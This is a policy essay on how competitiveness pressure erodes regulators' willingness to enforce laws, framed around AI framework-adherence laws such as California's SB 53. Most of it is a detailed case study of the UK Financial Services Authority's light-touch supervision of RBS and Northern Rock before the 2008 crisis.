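# Competitiveness Pressure and the Will to Enforce AI Safety Laws

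## How competitiveness pressure can reach an enforcer

Competitiveness pressure is any demand that a regulator be less strict so that its jurisdiction doesn't lose business, investment or a technological lead. The standard example is Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which had a statutory duty to consider the country's competitive position and supervised banks lightly in the years before the 2008 crisis. Companies and officials now make the same argument about artificial intelligence, warning that a country with strict rules could lose the lead in an international race. Legislators have begun to pass framework-adherence laws, which require an AI developer to publish its own safety framework and penalise it for breaking that framework. California's SB 53 is one such law, and the state attorney general has had the power to enforce it since 1 January 2026.

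An AI safety law does little unless somebody is willing to enforce it. Whether competitiveness pressure weakens that willingness depends on how pressure from a minister's speech or a company's complaint reaches the official who decides whether to open a case.

### Enforcement discretion

A regulator rarely has to act on every breach it hears of. It can choose which cases to open, how hard to pursue them and which law to apply, a freedom lawyers call enforcement discretion. The U.S. Supreme Court gave good reasons for this discretion in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), after the Food and Drug Administration had refused a request from death-row prisoners to act against the drugs that states used in executions. The majority reasoned that an agency must consider not only whether a violation occurred, but also whether pursuing it is the best use of its resources, whether it is likely to win, whether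 the action fits its wider policies, and whether it has enough resources to act at all. Courts should therefore presume that they cannot review a refusal to enforce, unless Congress has given the agency guidelines to follow. Justice Marshall accepted the outcome but rejected the presumption, writing that discretion can be "a veil for laziness, corruption, incompetency, lack of will".

Enforcement appetite is a regulator's willingness to open cases, demand information and seek penalties when the law allows but does not require it. In *The Making of Good Supervision*, an International Monetary Fund paper published after the banking crisis, Elliott, Narain and colleagues (2010) separated the "ability" to supervise (resources, authority, organisation) from the "will" to act, which includes a readiness to question common wisdom and make unpopular decisions. They judged the will particularly hard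 to build. It needs a clear mandate, operational independence, skilled staff and some distance from the industry, and competitiveness pressure can weaken any of these.

How a duty is drafted also affects how much will an enforcer needs. An officer can enforce a speed limit, which is a bright-line rule, with a radar reading, but enforcing a duty to drive with reasonable care, which is a principle, means persuading a court that this driver, on this road, fell short of it. Principles-based regulation relies on duties of the second kind, which state a broad outcome and leave the firm to decide how to meet it. It can catch conduct that no rule-writer foresaw, but every case requires a contestable judgement. Duties can be more or less specific, and legislators can choose differently at different levels. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) examines how specifically legislation, regulation and voluntary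 standards should each set out nine safety practices that the British government had listed for frontier AI companies.

Under a framework-adherence law, the company writes much of its own duty, and the enforcer asks whether the company did what it published rather than whether what it did was safe. That can make for an easy case if the company promised to run a particular test before release and did not run it, but the company also decides how concrete its promises are. The state also gives up some control when it writes a vague duty itself. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), on ethics work inside technology companies, warns that overly vague regulation will very likely end in deference to standards that the industry offers.

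### Capture and competition between jurisdictions

Scholars have two main ideas about why an official with the power to act might hold back. One is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the agency that oversees it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes George Stigler, the economist who formalised the theory, as saying that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Capture doesn't require bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists the ordinary routes as the industry's greater expertise, the movement of staff between agency and firm, and the power of large companies to set the agenda while voters' interests stay diffuse. *Law Proofing the Future* counts AI among the sectors most at risk because the technology changes quickly and a few companies hold most of the information and resources.

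An enforcer can also face pressure in the other direction. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, points out that AI threatens the economic position of schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies, and that any of them might try to sway such a regulator. Presumably they would often want it to be stricter.

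Competition between jurisdictions can weaken enforcement even when no official has been captured. A regulator may believe in a rule and still ease off because firms can move, or say they can. In the years before the 2008 crisis, the City of New York commissioned a report that contrasted America's "thicket of complicated rules" for finance with Britain's use of principles. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of this style of argument, cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage", the movement of activity to whichever regime is laxest, would carry AI development to places with minimal oversight. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) combines capture with competition between jurisdictions. In its account, governments compete through their rules while companies try to capture those rules, and everyone has to balance the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmented regulation.

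American environmental law has been the best place to test whether competition changes enforcement, because the states enforce federal statutes and their records can be compared. The race-to-the-bottom theory predicts that a state will relax enforcement when its rivals are laxer but will not tighten it to the same degree when they are stricter. *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (Woods, 2006) found that states adjusted their enforcement of surface-mining rules in response to that of regional competitors. David Konisky's work on air, water and hazardous-waste enforcement from 1985 to 2000, as reported by the political science site Good Authority, also found states reacting to one another, but without the predicted asymmetry. A later paper by Konisky and Woods, *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, used 35 years of mining and air-pollution data and did find the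 asymmetry, which in mining was stronger under Republican presidents.

The evidence has shifted towards the theory, at least for mines and smokestacks, but the easing may have limits. *Global financial centre and its regulators* (Cañón Salazar, Thanassoulis and Tanaka, 2025) models several financial regulators who all have growth objectives. They deregulate somewhat to compete, but stop short of what banks would like if the costs of financial instability are large. This result is theoretical and assumes that regulators see those costs clearly.

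### The channels

Pressure reaches an enforcer by at least seven channels, and the most formal is the wording of its mandate. A legislature may impose a have-regard duty, which obliges the regulator to consider competitiveness when it acts, as the FSA's statute did. Or it may make competitiveness a secondary objective, which the regulator must advance wherever this is compatible with its primary ones. Either gives a firm a legal text to cite when it complains. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, has noted that unclear or conflicting mandates may explain part of the supervisory failure before 2008. The international principles for bank supervision now put the safety and soundness of banks ahead of a supervisor's other tasks.

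Governments can also put pressure on an enforcer more openly, by appointing and removing its leaders. In January 2025 British ministers pushed out Marcus Bokkerink, chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), about halfway through his five-year term. According to the BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair*, they were not convinced that the CMA was focused enough on growth. His interim replacement was a former head of Amazon UK. The official announcement, UK Parliament's *The Competition and Markets Authority* (2025), describes his departure as a resignation. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president may remove members of independent agencies at will, overturning 91 years of precedent, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's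 Executor But Preserves the Fed's Independence*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that whoever shapes an agency's leadership can therefore shape its enforcement priorities.

Pressure can also reach an enforcer less visibly, through its funding. State banking departments in the United States rely on fees from the banks they supervise, and *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012) reports the suspicion that they cater to those banks as a result. The research behind that article had an unusually good design. By law, federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same bank at fixed intervals, so researchers can compare their decisions for the same bank under the same rules. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. The states' leniency is well established, but its cause is less certain. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), in *Inconsistent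 Regulators*, attributed part of the difference to capture and part to the characteristics of the staff, while the abstract of the later, published version refers more broadly to institutional design and incentives.

Reliance on the industry's tax revenue creates the same pressure indirectly. When a state treasury draws much of its income from a handful of technology companies, its officials have a reason to ask the companies' regulator, however politely, why it is opening a new investigation.

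A higher authority can also threaten to override the law. In the United States this usually means preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, but states do something similar to their own agencies. Many have passed "No More Stringent" laws, which bar environmental regulators from going beyond the federal minimum. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, traced the spread of these laws to economic competition between states. The threat can discourage enforcement before anyone carries it out, since few enforcers want to spend two years building a case under a statute that may not survive.

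The cost of litigation can also limit an enforcer. *The Behavior of Administrative Agencies* (Posner, 1974) models an agency that values each case at its public benefit multiplied by the chance of winning. The agency must stay within its appropriation, but the defendant has no such limit. In a worked example, the agency has $50 to divide among twenty small cases, worth $10 each to the public, and five large ones, worth $40 each. Its best plan is to spend $1.66 on each small case and $3.36 on each large one, while each large defendant spends $8.44. The agency then expects to win 87% of the small cases and 43% of the large ones. In the paper's sample of contested Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cases from 1938 to 1965, 44% of the antitrust cases were dismissed, compared with 20% of all cases, which is consistent with the model.

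The last channel is self-censorship, in which officials adjust before anyone complains. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* used a survey of American state environmental managers and found them sensitive to how their decisions affected industry. The CMA is another example. A chronology by the law firm Willkie shows that the authority had announced a Growth and Investment Council before its chair, Bokkerink, left. It had also written to the government on 13 January 2025, eight days before his departure, to say that it was "fully supportive" of the focus on growth.

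### A threshold for acting

Posner's formula for the value of a case has no term for political loss. Adding one gives a simple test. The numbers that follow are illustrative and measure nothing real. An enforcer acts if

p × B > C + L

where p is the chance of winning, B the benefit of winning, C the cost of the case and L the political loss that the enforcer expects from bringing it. Let B be 10 and C be 2. Under a clear rule, with p at 0.8, the expected benefit is 8, and after the cost of the case the enforcer can bear a political loss of up to 6. Under a vague rule, with p at 0.4, the expected benefit is 4 and the tolerable loss only 2. Halving the chance of winning has cut the resistance to pressure by two-thirds, because the enforcer pays C either way.

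The threat of override also lowers the expected benefit of enforcement. If there is a one-in-four chance that a higher authority will displace the law before judgment, making a win worthless, the expected benefit falls by a quarter.

| Illustrative case | Expected benefit | Largest political loss the enforcer can bear |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rule | 8 | 6 |
| Vague rule | 4 | 2 |
| Clear rule, one-in-four risk of override | 6 | 4 |
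| Vague rule, one-in-four risk of override | 3 | 1 |

Other channels affect other terms. A rich defendant raises C and lowers p. The prospect of dismissal raises L. A competitiveness mandate, or a captured official's sympathy for the industry, lowers B because the enforcer sees less value in winning.

Rearranged, the test requires p to exceed (C + L) / B. The enforcer needs a 20% chance of winning if there is no political loss and a 50% chance if the loss is 3. Political pressure therefore has the same effect as a demand for stronger evidence, and an official who drops a case under pressure can truthfully say that the evidence did not meet the office's standard.

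The test's main defect is that it treats each case alone. Posner noted that a win also sets a precedent, which makes the next similar case easier and may deter other firms. The first case under a new statute therefore has an unusually large B, but it may also have an unusually low p, because no court has yet settled what the statute means.

### Reading inaction

A regulator may bring no cases because firms are complying, the evidence is weak, it has too few staff, or pressure has deterred it. The docket is empty whichever explanation is true, and an agency that is simply afraid can cite the legitimate reasons on the Supreme Court's list. In Posner's model, however, a preference for small cases can be a sensible use of a limited budget and need not show "timidity".

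Posner also tried to test for capture directly. He reasoned that if dominant firms controlled the FTC, it would bring many weak cases to harass their competitors and lose a good share of them, and he saw no such pattern. But the test cannot detect capture that keeps an agency from bringing cases at all, because it relies on how often the agency's cases are dismissed.

The handling of cases and laws offers better signs. If investigators gathered evidence and their superiors then closed the case, universal compliance is an unlikely explanation. Delay can be another sign, since Agarwal and colleagues argued that inconsistent oversight of banks slows corrective action, though a slow case may just be a hard one. An enforcer may also bring narrower charges, pursuing a missed filing but not the unsafe conduct behind it. By Posner's reasoning, this could be innocent, because charges based on settled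 law are more likely to succeed.

Staffing cuts are hard to classify because they turn a lack of will, often outside the agency, into a lack of ability within it. The agency can then truthfully say it lacks staff. Competitiveness pressure can also bypass the enforcer entirely if a legislature amends a law before anyone has used it. The enforcer's record then contains no decision to examine.

None of these signs is conclusive alone. It helps if the change closely follows a demand, and letters, speeches and sworn testimony help too. The clearest evidence comes from comparing how different enforcers apply the same rule to the same firm, as the rotation of bank examiners made possible, but few regulators work in a way that allows this comparison.

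Even when events are well documented, it can be hard to tell whether pressure influenced the CMA. Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent chair highlights the political tightrope*, another law firm's account, describes a government "Strategic Steer" towards growth after Bokkerink's departure and a programme to change how the authority works, so the direction of influence is fairly clear in that case. An earlier case is harder to interpret. In 2023 the CMA blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Britain "bad for business". The CMA approved the deal after Microsoft restructured its offer, and Smith later described the authority as "tough and fair". The approval could mean that the new terms met the CMA's objections, or that Smith's complaint made it more willing to accept them.

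## The Financial Services Authority and London's competitive position, 1997 to 2007

Ministers pressed the CMA towards growth through appointments and letters, but Parliament had gone further with the FSA by writing a concern for competitiveness into its founding statute. In May 1997 the new Labour government announced that a single body would regulate the whole financial industry, replacing regulators that included the Bank of England's banking supervisors, the Treasury's insurance directorate and several self-regulating organisations. The FSA took over banking supervision under an Act of 1998 and received its full powers from the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*.

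### Competitiveness in the 2000 Act

Section 2(2) of the Act gave the FSA four objectives: market confidence, public awareness, the protection of consumers and the reduction of financial crime. Competitiveness appeared instead in section 2(3), which listed seven matters to which the FSA "must have regard". Paragraph (e) covered the international character of financial services and "the desirability of maintaining the competitive position of the United Kingdom".

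The FSA had to act, so far as was reasonably possible, in a way compatible with its objectives, but it only had to consider the matters on the list. If it carefully considered London's position and then adopted a strict rule anyway, it had met this duty. It had no duty to win business for the City, and the Act did not rank competitiveness above the other six matters. HM Treasury's explanatory notes to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* state, of a similar list on consumer protection, that the FSA did not have to place particular weight on any one factor.

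Section 2(4) further limited the duty to making rules, issuing codes or general guidance, and settling the general policy behind the FSA's other work. An official deciding whether to fine a particular bank therefore had no statutory duty to weigh the effect on London. But the duty covered the policies that governed such decisions, such as how closely to supervise large banks or how far to trust their managers. In the terms of the threshold test, a policy can lower the value an enforcer sees in a whole class of cases before anyone considers an individual case.

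Several other matters on the list also favoured restraint. The FSA had to consider whether burdens on firms were proportionate to their benefits, whether it was helping innovation, and what responsibilities belonged to a firm's own managers. Neither the objectives nor the list included financial stability, which Parliament added as a separate objective only in 2010. Until then, the closest objective was market confidence.

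The Act also required the FSA to maintain a Practitioner Panel to represent firms, and to explain its reasons in writing if it disagreed with the panel. Consumers had a panel with the same formal rights. The Treasury could order an independent inquiry after a serious regulatory failure, but the Conservative minister Mark Hoban told MPs in December 2011 that no minister had ever used that power (Hansard, *Royal Bank of Scotland (FSA Report)*, 2011).

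### The speeches and the letter

Under the statute, the FSA had to consider London's competitive position, and ministers told it what conclusion they expected. On 24 May 2005 the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, launched a Better Regulation Action Plan for British regulators generally. He promised no inspection or form-filling without justification, and "not just a light touch but a limited touch".

Two days later the Prime Minister criticised the FSA. Blair (2005), in *Speech on Risk and the State*, argued that Britain had become too frightened of ordinary risks. He complained that teachers dared not take children on school trips and that respectable companies saw the FSA as "hugely inhibiting of efficient business". He named no company and gave no example. He had also just said that, according to the OECD and the IMF, Britain was very lightly regulated by international standards.

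Blair argued that regulators overreach because the public condemns an official who fails to regulate a risk that then causes harm, but hardly anyone rewards an official who declines to regulate and turns out to be right. He called this "a one-sided bet" and concluded that regulators "will always err on the side of caution". If he was right, political pressure for restraint only corrects an existing bias. The FSA's reply suggests that, at least with large banks, it was biased toward regulating too little.

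Callum McCarthy, the FSA's chairman, replied to Blair in writing within days. He protested that the remarks were "damaging to our influence", according to Accountancy Age's *FSA slams Blair over criticism*, citing The Independent. Most of what has become public from the letter, however, is reassurance. *The FSA's Defense Against Blair's Attack on it* (Black, 2015) gives the fullest account. William Black, a former American savings-and-loan regulator, regards the FSA of this period as a sham, so his adjectives need discounting, but he goes through the letter point by point.

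McCarthy compared the supervision of two similar banks, Citigroup and HSBC. American regulators had 30 full-time staff working inside Citigroup, plus specialists, while the FSA had six people for HSBC, none working full-time on that bank or based there. He added that the FSA, unlike the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), did not focus on enforcement, and that its enforcement cases had fallen by two-thirds in three years. The FSA preferred to send "Dear CEO" letters warning firms of problems. It confirmed the HSBC figure in its post-mortem, *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011).

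The letter shows what the chairman thought a prime minister would want to hear. He defended his agency by pointing to how little it did, and the FSA's board raised no objection when it saw a copy. The letter does not show that Blair's speech made supervision lighter, because the FSA had six people supervising HSBC before the speech.

Brown did not support the FSA. Professional Adviser, relaying the Daily Telegraph, reported that the FSA had at first thought the Chancellor was on its side, until the Treasury declared that he "is at one with" Blair. MPA's *FSA refuses disclosure of Blair letter* reported that the FSA then refused The Independent's request to release the letter, saying it needed an "open and uninhibited relationship with government". The FSA later released the text with two sentences removed, and in September 2007 the Information Commissioner's Office decided in *Financial Services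 Authority* (2007) that those sentences could stay secret. Black places the missing passage among McCarthy's claims about London's appeal to international banks.

Ed Balls, the Treasury minister responsible for the City, said on 14 June 2006 that nothing should "put at risk a light-touch, risk-based regulatory regime". That October, Brown told the Commons he would base competitiveness partly on a "light-touch regulatory environment". When the National Audit Office praised the FSA in April 2007, Balls welcomed the finding as good for the competitiveness of British finance.

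The Conservative opposition did not push for stricter regulation either. In the 2011 debate the Labour MP Chris Leslie reminded Hoban that he had urged the Treasury "to counter the pressure for greater regulation" in December 2007, three months after the run on the mortgage lender Northern Rock. An FSA chairman who wanted to be stricter in 2006 would have struggled to find a prominent ally in either main party.

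### London against New York

The comparison with America did much to strengthen the case for light supervision, because London could present itself as a place where governments did not rush to legislate after scandals. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress had passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts and threatened managers with criminal penalties. Blair attacked the act in the same speech, saying that it had added an average of $2.4 million to each company's auditing costs and that compliance was taking more than 2.5% of turnover at firms with revenue below $100 million.

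McCarthy also made the comparison, telling Blair that international firms always rated Britain favourably when asked to choose between regulators. He quoted an industry body that put London a "length ahead on New York". Foreign officials were arriving in a steady stream to study the FSA's methods.

Americans drew the same lesson. In November 2006 the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a private group of business figures and academics, urged the SEC to rely more on principles and risk assessments. The report that New York City had commissioned, which complained of a thicket of rules, followed in January 2007. The consulting firm McKinsey wrote it for Mayor Michael Bloomberg and Senator Charles Schumer. British ministers were citing New York's troubles as a reason to keep regulation light, while New York's politicians cited London's success as a reason to loosen American rules. Firms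 with offices in both cities could use each government's argument when lobbying the other.

International banks' preference for London is harder to interpret. Black compares it to teenagers always wanting to hold the party at the house where the parents don't check. That fits some of the evidence, but a bank might also prefer London because it could deal with one regulator for banking, insurance and securities instead of several American agencies. A survey of which regulator firms like best cannot show whether they prefer it for its competence or its leniency.

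### Supervising Royal Bank of Scotland

The FSA described its method as "risk-based" and "principles-based". It rarely used the phrase "light touch", which came mainly from politicians. It scored each firm by multiplying the likelihood of a failure by the harm it could do. About every two years it sent a large bank's board a letter listing the risks it had found and the actions for the bank to take. Between letters it relied heavily on the bank's managers and internal controls.

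In 2006 the FSA added a "regulatory dividend" for firms that were well run and open with the regulator. These firms could expect less frequent assessments, more trust in their managers and perhaps lower capital requirements. In effect, the FSA promised to use its discretion less against firms that cooperated.

RBS was by then one of the world's largest banks, with 226,400 employees and a presence in more than 50 countries by the end of 2007. The FSA's report gives the size of the team that supervised it:

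| Date | Managers | Team members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| October 2006 | 1 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| September 2007 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| October 2007 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| October 2008 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| June 2011 | 3 | 20 | 23 |

Some of the staff counts include halves because the FSA combined its RBS and Barclays teams, 12 people in all, under one manager in February 2007, and the review counted half of the joint team for each bank. This probably explains why newspaper figures differ. City AM's *RBS REPORT* gave six supervisors in August 2007, which is half of 12, while City AM's *FSA admits it joined market mass delusion* gave five for 2007, which matches the September count. The count was lowest, at four and a half, in October 2007, the month RBS completed its takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. Other staff had left to work on the wider crisis.

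The team held 511 meetings with RBS between January 2005 and October 2008, slightly more than the average of 472 for the largest British retail banking groups. But it lacked time to investigate and was not expected to contradict the bank's management. One person covered RBS's investment banking business and, from February 2007, Barclays' as well. That person left in September 2007, and the FSA did not find a replacement until the end of April 2008. In the meantime a colleague did the work on top of an existing job.

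In 2005 the FSA's supervisors identified the size and growth of RBS's commercial property lending as a key risk, and they considered capping its commercial lending. They decided that growth was a matter for the bank's executives and board, and asked for better stress tests instead. As usual, they showed the bank's chief executive a draft of that year's letter before sending it to his board. He proposed changes, and the FSA's reviewers later concluded that the team should have refused two of them. One may have hidden from the board that the FSA had not always found its dealings with the executives constructive. The other may have weakened a warning about how the bank managed the risks of its corporate lending.

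By 2007 the FSA trusted RBS more. On 25 October, just after the ABN AMRO deal closed and about six weeks after the run on Northern Rock, it sent the bank a letter granting it a "regulatory dividend", meaning lighter supervision. The letter set 16 actions for RBS, compared with 42 in 2005, and excluded the risks of the takeover from the assessment. Nobody at the FSA had formally judged whether those risks were acceptable, because the law did not require RBS to seek the FSA's approval for the bid.

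Only one of the 61 major topics that the FSA's board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the financial soundness of banks. Many of the others concerned the treatment of customers, an understandable priority after mis-selling scandals in pensions, mortgages and investments.

It is hard to tell from the staffing record alone how much of this came from competitiveness pressure. Managers explained the 2007 merger as part of a strategy of "fewer, better staff", under which the budget would fund more senior managers and fewer junior posts. Specialists who might have examined the banks' risks spent much of 2006 and 2007 checking the models that banks had built for Basel II, the new international rules on capital. A regulator under no such pressure might have given the same administrative reasons, but it would have found it harder to leave staff numbers so low without anybody in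 government asking why.

### Liquidity and Northern Rock

The FSA's handling of liquidity, a bank's ability to pay its debts when they fall due, is a clearer case, because the regulator knew its rules were inadequate and left them in place. A rule dating from 1996 required large retail banks to hold enough easily sold sterling assets to cover their net sterling payments to wholesale lenders over the next five business days, plus 5% of the retail deposits that customers could withdraw in that time.

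Suppose a bank holds £10 billion of such assets. It owes wholesale lenders £6 billion net in sterling this week. Customers can also withdraw £80 billion of deposits, and the rule assumed that 5%, or £4 billion, would go. The bank's ratio is 10 / (6 + 4), or 100%, so it passes. It would still pass if it also owed £50 billion in dollars this week, or another £50 billion in sterling on the sixth business day, because the rule counted neither. The rule also left out off-balance-sheet promises to lend.

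In October 2003 the FSA acknowledged deficiencies in the rule in a discussion paper and suggested possible replacements. In April 2004 it decided not to follow up with a formal consultation. Until early 2007 it pursued reform only through international talks, which had been slow in the past.

No global standard for liquidity existed, so a purely British rule would have imposed a cost on British banks that their foreign rivals did not bear. Arguments from competitiveness should have the most effect in such a case. But the FSA found different reasons in its own records. Capital reform had taken priority, and the "house view" was that the risk was low. BBC News' *Abdication at the Royal Bank* mentioned the 2004 decision alongside the FSA's defence that it was under pressure to regulate lightly, but no document links the two as cause and effect.

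Supervisors did not check closely even for breaches of the weak rule. A central department monitored the banks' returns and alerted supervisors only to exceptions. RBS mistakenly counted some non-sterling assets as sterling and overstated its ratio from March 2006. Its true ratio was below the minimum from 21 April 2006 to 5 July 2007 and averaged 69%. The FSA learned of the error when RBS reported it in July 2007.

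The FSA's reviewers applied a draft of the later international standard to RBS's position at the end of August 2008 to see how much the rule had missed. To meet the standard, the bank would have needed between £125 billion and £166 billion more in high-quality liquid assets, or much less short-term borrowing. The reviewers found that RBS would then have lasted longer, but they could not tell whether it would have survived.

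The FSA supervised Northern Rock less closely than its own methods called for. Supervisors held eight scheduled "close and continuous" meetings with the bank between January 2005 and 9 August 2007. RBS had 83 from 2005 to 2007. Responsibility for Northern Rock passed between three departments, each with a different head. After assessing the bank in February 2006, the FSA set no programme of actions for it and lengthened the interval before its next full assessment to 36 months, compared with 24 months for RBS.

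The RBS team largely followed the FSA's policy, and competitiveness could have shaped that policy. The Northern Rock supervisors fell short of the policy, which points first to poor management. Political pressure might also have contributed by making supervision of a seemingly healthy bank feel unimportant, but the pattern of meetings and departments can be explained without it.

### Enforcement in London and Washington

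McCarthy's boast to Blair that enforcement cases had fallen by two-thirds is the regulator's own description of a change in its willingness to enforce. Black goes further and claims that the FSA took no effective action against the City's largest institutions before the crisis, and that the few cases it brought were overwhelmingly against small firms. Under Posner's model, that pattern could have an innocent explanation.

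The large insurer Legal & General had also challenged the FSA before the tribunal that heard appeals against its decisions. The Independent's *FSA chief McCarthy apologises to City for watchdog's 'failures'* reported that McCarthy later apologised to the City, regretting that the FSA had taken so long to accept that firms had legitimate complaints about the fairness of its enforcement process. A hard dispute over procedure gives a regulator a reason to bring fewer cases that is unrelated to competition with New York.

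The best-known academic comparison of British and American enforcement is by John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University. His *Law and the Market* (2007) argued that countries with similar securities laws differ greatly in how intensively they enforce them, and that the United States was the outlier, which he saw as both an advantage and a drawback. Investors may pay more for the shares of a foreign company that lists in New York because listing there exposes it to the SEC and American courts. On this view, strict enforcement can make a market competitive, although a controlling shareholder who profits from weak scrutiny may still choose London. If Coffee was right, ministers who wanted to protect the City's position should have worried about too little enforcement as well as too much.

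Comparisons between the FSA and the SEC still need care. The FSA supervised banks, insurers, brokers and tens of thousands of smaller firms, while the SEC dealt with securities and left banks to other agencies. American shareholders also bring class actions, which punish misconduct but don't appear in any regulator's figures. Raw totals count a late filing and a major fraud as one case each. Enforcement statistics also omit warning letters that make a bank change course, so a regulator that solved problems early would look inactive. But this defence of the FSA assumes that its supervisors could spot the problems, and it had only four and a half supervisors assigned to RBS.

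Larger teams did not guarantee success either. Citigroup, with its 30 resident American supervisors, needed a government rescue in 2008.

The most useful comparison may be between the earlier and later FSA. Lord Turner, who became chairman in September 2008, wrote in the foreword to the FSA's report that its fines had more than trebled in three years and that it was bringing significantly more major cases. The RBS team had grown to 23. Parliament had added the stability objective by then, but the competitiveness clause remained in force until the FSA was abolished.

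## What the inquiries of 2008 to 2012 blamed

Between March 2008 and December 2011 the FSA published three accounts of its own failures, and a committee of MPs published another in July 2009. The FSA first blamed poor management. It added political demands for a competitive City to its official explanation only later, and how much those demands explain is open to dispute.

### Poor management, then a mistaken philosophy

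In October 2007, a month after the run on Northern Rock, the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, asked internal auditors to review how the FSA had supervised the bank. The summary the FSA released the following March described failures of ordinary management. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) picked out the decision of an internal panel to put Northern Rock under the lightest regime available. Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern* lists seven improvements the FSA promised. They include more contact between its senior managers and the largest firms and more attention to liquidity, but none concerns London's competitive position.

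Sants conceded that the supervision had fallen below an acceptable standard, but he thought it "impossible to judge" whether better work would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). One of the FSA's non-executive directors later told Turner that even perfect supervision under the same rules would have made almost no difference to the wider crisis.

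Turner developed that idea in *The Turner Review* (2009), which the Chancellor commissioned in October 2008. He traced the crisis to very low interest rates, investors' search for slightly higher returns, and the growing trade in repackaged loans, which most experts believed spread risk. He called the label "light touch" a caricature, but wrote that the FSA had worked from a philosophy that markets generally correct themselves and that a bank's managers judge its risks better than a regulator can.

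His account of the FSA's past approach does not mention London's competitiveness or the ministers who had urged restraint. The omission is odd, because a page earlier he insisted that the International Monetary Fund needed freedom from political pressure if it was to warn governments about growing risks.

### Political pressure enters the explanation

Three months later, on 9 June 2009, Turner did address competitiveness, saying that the FSA would put less emphasis on London's position among financial centres. The Financial Transparency Coalition's *Confessions of the London regulator* (2009) quotes a Financial Times report of his remarks. He added that regulators in many countries had worried too much about making their home markets attractive to the industry. The crisis had cost so much, he said, that the competitive advantage would have had to be "extremely strong" to justify the risk.

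Turner gave MPs a fuller explanation, recorded in the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009). Before the crisis, he said, critics had called the FSA heavy and intrusive, and members on both sides of the House had made speeches asking for less regulation. If the FSA had told mortgage banks to rein in their lending in 2004, many people, perhaps including MPs, would have accused it of keeping ordinary people from owning homes. His example shows that the pressure was broader than competitiveness, since a minister could want easy mortgages without worrying about competition from New York.

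Mervyn King, the Governor of the Bank of England, thought a stricter Financial Services Authority (FSA) would have lost the argument with the banks. Banks that had made large profits for almost ten years would have asked how officials with less expertise dared to question them. They would have lobbied Westminster, and the FSA could not have proved that their risks would end badly. King thought enforcing stricter rules would have been "a pretty lonely job".

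The MPs found Turner's link between supervision and politics "plausible", but they did not accept it as an excuse. They wrote that the FSA was an independent body and "did not need permission from politicians to regulate financial institutions properly". In that passage they did not mention that Parliament had told the FSA to consider London's competitive position.

They also doubted that the FSA's new resolve would last through the next boom, and noted that it was easy to be tough while the public favoured it. They wanted some rules that would restrain lending automatically as it grew, so that a supervisor would not have to prove its case against each resistant bank. Bright-line rules like these would take less will to enforce.

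In August Turner criticised the competitiveness duty itself. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2009), a blog post on his interview with Prospect magazine, quotes his view that the FSA should be "very, very wary" of treating London's competitiveness as a major aim. The journalist Ian Fraser quotes a longer version, in which Turner added that this was unpopular to say "because it has been defined as an aim". The Act had listed it only as one of seven matters to consider, not as an aim. One interview remark is not enough to tell whether Turner was speaking loosely or the FSA's leaders had come to treat the duty as something closer to an objective, which would make the clause more powerful in practice than on paper.

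Turner was right that his position was unpopular. Boris Johnson, then Mayor of London, objected that it would harm the City's competitiveness. Prosser (2009), in *The banks are their own worst enemies*, described politicians and officials dismissing, one after another, the tax on bank transactions that Turner had floated in the same interview. A Financial Times comment carried in Euro2day's *Regulating the City* supported Turner.

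### The verdict on RBS

By December 2011, when the FSA's board published its report on RBS, competitiveness was an established part of the explanation. The reviewers wrote that senior FSA managers had designed a seriously mistaken approach to supervision, influenced by a widely held but wrong belief that the financial system was stable and by political pressure for a "light touch" regime that would support the competitiveness of British finance.

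The reviewers considered what would have happened if the FSA's leaders had proposed stricter measures before the summer of 2007, such as higher capital and liquidity requirements, caps on how fast a bank could grow, or close analysis of its loans. They thought it "almost certain" that the proposals would have met extensive complaints about a "heavy-handed, gold-plating approach which would harm London's competitiveness". Gold-plating means adding national requirements on top of an international standard.

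Nobody can check this prediction directly, because the FSA's leaders never made the proposals, but the industry's later behaviour supports it. After the Northern Rock review in 2008, the BBA, the trade association for British banks, called it important for the industry that the FSA keep its "proportionate regulatory framework". Risk.net's *FSA: Financial firms worried about UK going it alone* reported that financial firms responded to the Turner Review in 2009, when RBS was already in state hands, by warning that new British rules made in isolation could harm the City's competitiveness. If firms argued this way after the worst banking crisis in living memory, they would surely have done so in 2006, when profits were high and ministers agreed with them.

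The reviewers also interviewed non-executive directors who had sat on the board before the crisis, and concluded from these interviews that the board had accepted political constraints that made it unacceptable to gold-plate international standards. Apart from McCarthy's letter to Blair, this is the most direct evidence that pressure narrowed what the FSA would consider.

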